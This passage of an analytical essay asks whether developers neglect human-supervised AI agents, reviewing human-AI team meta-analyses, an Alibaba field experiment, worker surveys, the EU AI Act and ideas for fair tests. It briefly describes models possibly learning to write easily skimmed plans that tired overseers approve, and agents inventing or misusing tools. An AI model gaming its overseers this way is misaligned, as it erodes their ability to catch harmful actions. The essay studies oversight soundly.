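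In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the much broader argument that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without a single transformative advance. Their argument is about the incentives of whole institutions, so it doesn't need Dosi's account of how engineers search, but a bias against supervised designs would make the erosion more likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The four steps above don't require that assumption, since effort can favour one direction even when progress is slow.

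### Faults that nobody reports

The claim that developers neglect what they don't measure has some support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers largely measure an agent's success by outcomes such as speed and accuracy, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. This agrees with the review of evaluation papers in the previous section.

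Developers improve some things that no benchmark measures. OpenAI, for example, has promised to make its models nicer to work with. But users notice an irritating assistant at once and can complain, whereas someone who approves a harmful action may never learn that it was harmful. Developers therefore get a weaker signal about poor oversight than about most other unmeasured faults.

The signal could even be misleading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a tired user who approves a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, the model may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a possibility, with evidence for only parts of the process, such as a study in which users preferred and trusted models that validated them too readily.

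### Did supervised designs lose on merit?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap between the two sets.

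Both reviews report Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much scores typically vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.35 means an average 3.5 points lower. These are the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
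| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because picking the better of two measured results after the fact tends to pick the luckier one, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

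The 2024 review found that the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues had both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
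| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI's advice. This is the most serious evidence against the four-step argument. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and supervision might then lower average performance however much work went into it.

However, most of these experiments tested the same design. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better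 alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a lead for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The people in these experiments also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included an experiment in which participants were told the correct answers.

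In those experiments the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (+0.12), compared with −0.17 where participants got no feedback. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI explained its advice | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations seem to help when people get feedback on whether to believe them. But the positive estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero effect, and no experiment varied only the feedback. Berger and colleagues say that only such an experiment could establish the cause.

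The 2026 review also has problems. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the result that matters most here comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the data. The review included only peer-reviewed studies, so many must have tested models that companies have since replaced.

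### Supervising an agent at work

Advising someone on a photograph is quite different from supervising an agent through a long task. A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba comes closer to that kind of supervision. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report on 647 customer-service workers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Some supervised an agent that handled standard requests, less than 10% of all chats, and dealt with the other chats themselves. The rest handled every chat without the agent.

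The agent made chats shorter on average, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent could handle. Software watched these chats and alerted the supervisor if one seemed to be going wrong. When the agent had met a problem it couldn't solve, the supervisor usually kept up the quality of service. When the alert came because the customer was already annoyed, supervisors did less well, sending fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. Supervisors who stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer was annoyed, did better.

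Alibaba compared supervised agents with people but had no group of customers served by an unsupervised agent, so the experiment can't show whether the supervisors were worth having. It does show that the supervised design could obviously be improved, because a company can send such alerts earlier. Alibaba also paid workers by the number of chats they handled when the chats were of a kind the agent could handle, while their pay for other chats depended partly on quality. That can't have encouraged supervisors to step in early.

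More recent agents can do far more under human direction. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a team of agents that ran X-ray experiments while scientists set the aims and revised them as they learned more. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's contribution, and 59–68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Some participants were agents, so not all of this was human supervision. Because the figures measure who took part, they don't establish that human involvement improved the experiments.

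Average performance leaves out one of the main purposes of supervision, preventing rare but serious harm. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, each worth 1. Working alone, it completes 950 of them and takes one harmful action that causes a loss of 100, for a net value of 850. With a supervisor it completes only 920, because people sometimes overrule it wrongly, but the supervisor has an even chance of stopping the harmful action. The expected net value is then 870, before the supervisor's wages. An experiment that counted only completed tasks would rank the unsupervised agent first. Most studies of human–AI teams are too short to measure events this rare reliably, so they can't show whether preventing them makes supervision worthwhile.

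### What workers want from agents

If buyers wanted supervised agents and couldn't get them, that would be good evidence of neglect. The nearest thing to a measure of such demand is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,500 American workers in early 2025 about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated how far they wanted AI to do each task for them, then how much collaboration it should involve, from none (1) to essential (5). Separately, 52 AI experts rated what agents could already do.

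In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose the middle of the scale, which Shao and colleagues call equal partnership. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. These figures suggest a large demand for agents that work with people. But workers also welcomed full automation of 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of the tasks, so workers must have wanted less involvement than the experts thought necessary on about a quarter of them all.

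The wording of the survey weakens the case further. Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who was happy to hand over a task, but doubted that the AI of early 2025 could do it, would have given a high score. People who are unsure also tend to pick the middle of a scale. The answers therefore combine what workers wanted with what they thought AI could do, and their view of what AI can do has probably changed a good deal since.

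Shao and colleagues also matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks in the survey. About 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers did not much want automated, and the companies were spread fairly evenly over wanted and unwanted tasks. So workers' preferences seem to have had little influence on what founders chose to work on. But the comparison does not show whether the companies' products let people supervise the work.

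Demand in the economist's sense may be quite different from what workers say they want. Managers usually buy the software, and they may care more about cost than about whether staff stay involved. Many Claude Code users were skipping permission checks even before auto mode became the default. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users like systems less when the design makes them think before accepting an answer. Some of the apparent neglect of supervision may therefore be a response to what buyers and users prefer.

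### Does autonomy carry over?

A developer could reply that a company doesn't have to choose. An agent that can finish a day's work alone should also be a better assistant, because it makes fewer mistakes for a person to correct. The experiments partly support this. In the 2024 review, AI improved people's performance most when it was stronger than they were (+0.74), and the 2026 review found the same pattern. METR's investigation at Anthropic is also consistent with this.

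How much carries over depends on what the agent leaves the person to do. Suppose that a task would take someone an hour, that an agent succeeds half the time, and that checking its work takes 10 minutes. If the person catches every failure and then does the task by hand, each task takes 40 minutes of their time on average:

10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40

If the agent's success rate rises to 80% and checking still takes 10 minutes, the average falls to 22 minutes. But if the more capable agent makes larger, more complicated changes that take 25 minutes to check, the average is 37 minutes, and nearly all the gain is lost. A team that measured only the success rate would see the same improvement in both cases.

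Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think checking agents' work is becoming harder. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can read them, and when several agents work together, the user may not be able to see what each one did. In a study the three cite, experienced programmers coped by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code which passed its tests was correct. Improving one ability may also make agents less reliable in other respects. Yin and colleagues, whom the three also cite, found that improving a model's "reasoning" made it more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

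People may also get worse at supervising. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a supervised design can get worse while the model inside it improves. The evidence on AI is still fairly thin, and includes programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. The effect is better established in industrial process control, which Bainbridge studied.

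Much of the progress on autonomy probably helps supervised agents too, because both use the same models. It is less likely to improve the things specific to supervision, such as how long the work takes to check, whether a person can interrupt it safely, and whether that person still understands it. These matter more as agents take on longer tasks, because there is more work to check at the end.

### Rules and taxes

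Governments, buyers or the developers themselves could still redirect some of the effort. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes watching for anomalies, interpreting the output, overriding it and intervening. Overseers should also stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

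The duty will probably affect the direction of design only modestly. Most coding agents, which developers use as their model for other agents, fall outside the high-risk categories it covers. By the time it applies, developers will have had more than another year to build up experience with the present designs. It also specifies what an overseer must be able to do but barely addresses whether a person could still do it on the hundredth approval of the day. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands when they had a stop button and permission requests, an arrangement that a provider might argue is enough.

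The Act would have more influence if regulators or standards bodies interpreted "effective" as something to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether overseers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. If providers had to report the results, they could compete on them, as they now do on task length. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such measures could be used to spy on staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without supervising any better.

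Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu would also change the financial incentives. Brynjolfsson suggests taxing wages no more heavily than capital and subsidising training, which companies underfund because trained staff can leave. He prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies, since it is often hard to tell whether a tool replaces workers or helps them. His caution is sensible, but such broad remedies would do little for supervision in particular, because a firm with cheaper labour might hire more people and still leave its agents unsupervised.

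### Buyers, insurers and public money

Large buyers can act faster than legislators. The Air Force moved machine-tool makers to numerical control partly by writing it into its specifications. A hospital group or government department could similarly refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier showed how often trained staff catch the agent's mistakes. One risk is that a buyer's requirements suit some users better than others, as the Air Force's suited aircraft makers better than small workshops. Specifying a result would leave suppliers freer than specifying a method, such as approval of every step.

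Insurers could do something similar by charging less for agents that people supervise well. In late 2025, several large American insurers instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful with AI in general, but it doesn't reward the company for supervising its agents better than its rivals do.

Public money could pay for what developers find slow and expensive, especially trials with people. Some already does, as when the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation helped to fund the survey by Shao and colleagues. Acemoglu warns that governments are often bad at picking technologies, and cites research which found that open-ended American defence awards produced more successful innovations than traditional ones. This suggests that governments would do better to fund several ways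 of supervising agents, and shared facilities for testing them, than to choose one design.

The same money could support new benchmarks. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) lists two that evaluate people and agents together, Collaborative Gym and CollabSkill. Shao and colleagues report that in Collaborative Gym, a person and an agent working together outperformed a fully autonomous agent on certain tasks that both could complete. But a benchmark redirects effort only if rival companies want to top it. ImageNet redirected effort after a single striking result, and no human-agent benchmark has yet had a similar influence on the companies that build agents.

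### After the incidents of 2026

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in by pausing some training and moving people to safety work. A pause holds back supervised and autonomous agents alike, so it doesn't change the direction of design by itself. The extra safety work might, but automatic monitors are easier to test automatically than tools that help people supervise, and they can keep up with thousands of agents, which no person can. They may well be the better protection against another attack of that kind, but they would do little to change what may be a neglect of human supervision.

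### Observations that would tell neglect from inferiority

At present, supervised designs trail on the measures that developers use, which is what one would expect whether engineers have neglected them or they are simply worse. Several observations would help to separate these explanations:

- **Equal effort.** Two teams start with the same model and the same budget. One improves how much the agent completes alone, and the other improves how well a person can supervise it. If the supervised version catches up after modest work, engineers had probably neglected it. If the gap remains after several rounds of improvement, it is probably inferior for that task.
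- **Practised supervisors.** Researchers give some supervisors, chosen at random, weeks of practice and feedback on their decisions. If only these supervisors do better than the agent alone, earlier experiments were partly measuring inexperience.
- **Stronger models.** Researchers follow the same teams as the model improves, and count serious harm as well as completed tasks. If people stop adding anything on either count, supervision has lost on merit.
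- **Purchases.** A company sells equally polished supervised and autonomous versions at the same price. If most buyers choose the autonomous one, they have a reason for doing so, though it may not be a good reason for the people whom the agent's mistakes affect.
- **Development records.** If companies often built supervised prototypes and dropped them after fair tests, Dosi's exclusion effect was not at work. If nobody proposed them, it may have been.

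The equal-effort comparison would be the most informative, and it is feasible. Google DeepMind has run a test of this kind, comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers. A comparison of agents would take more work, because every round of testing needs people, and the supervisors would have to improve along with the software. The development records would take almost no effort to examine, but companies rarely publish what they decided not to build.
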